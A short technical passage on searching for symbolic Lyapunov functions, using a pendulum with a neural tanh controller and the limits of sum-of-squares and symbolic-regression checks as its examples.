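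Sometimes the search cannot produce any suitable formula. The planar system has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane, and the generator cannot produce the Lyapunov function log(1 + x²) + y² because it has neither logarithms nor division. On the disc of radius 100 a quadratic V exists, but its coefficient of y² has to be about 2500 or more. The generator has no symbols for numbers and can only build them by repeated addition and similar operations, which is why Zou and colleagues set gravity, mass and length to 1 in their pendulum.

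A short V also does nothing to shorten a neural controller. For a pendulum with ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = sin x₁ + k(x), the function V = x₁² + x₂² gives

V̇ = 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂ sin x₁ + 2x₂k(x).

If k has 64 tanh neurons, all 64 remain in the query. A short formula for V still helps, because a neural V would multiply k(x) by the slopes of its own neurons. Zou and colleagues consider only systems with a known control law and leave the search for new controllers to future work. *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) combines sum-of-squares checks with neural controllers, but for barrier functions. A sum-of-squares check accepts only polynomials, so a tanh controller first needs polynomial bounds with a guaranteed error. Symbolic regression could also shorten the controller, but the proof would then apply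 only if the machine ran the fitted formula instead of the network.
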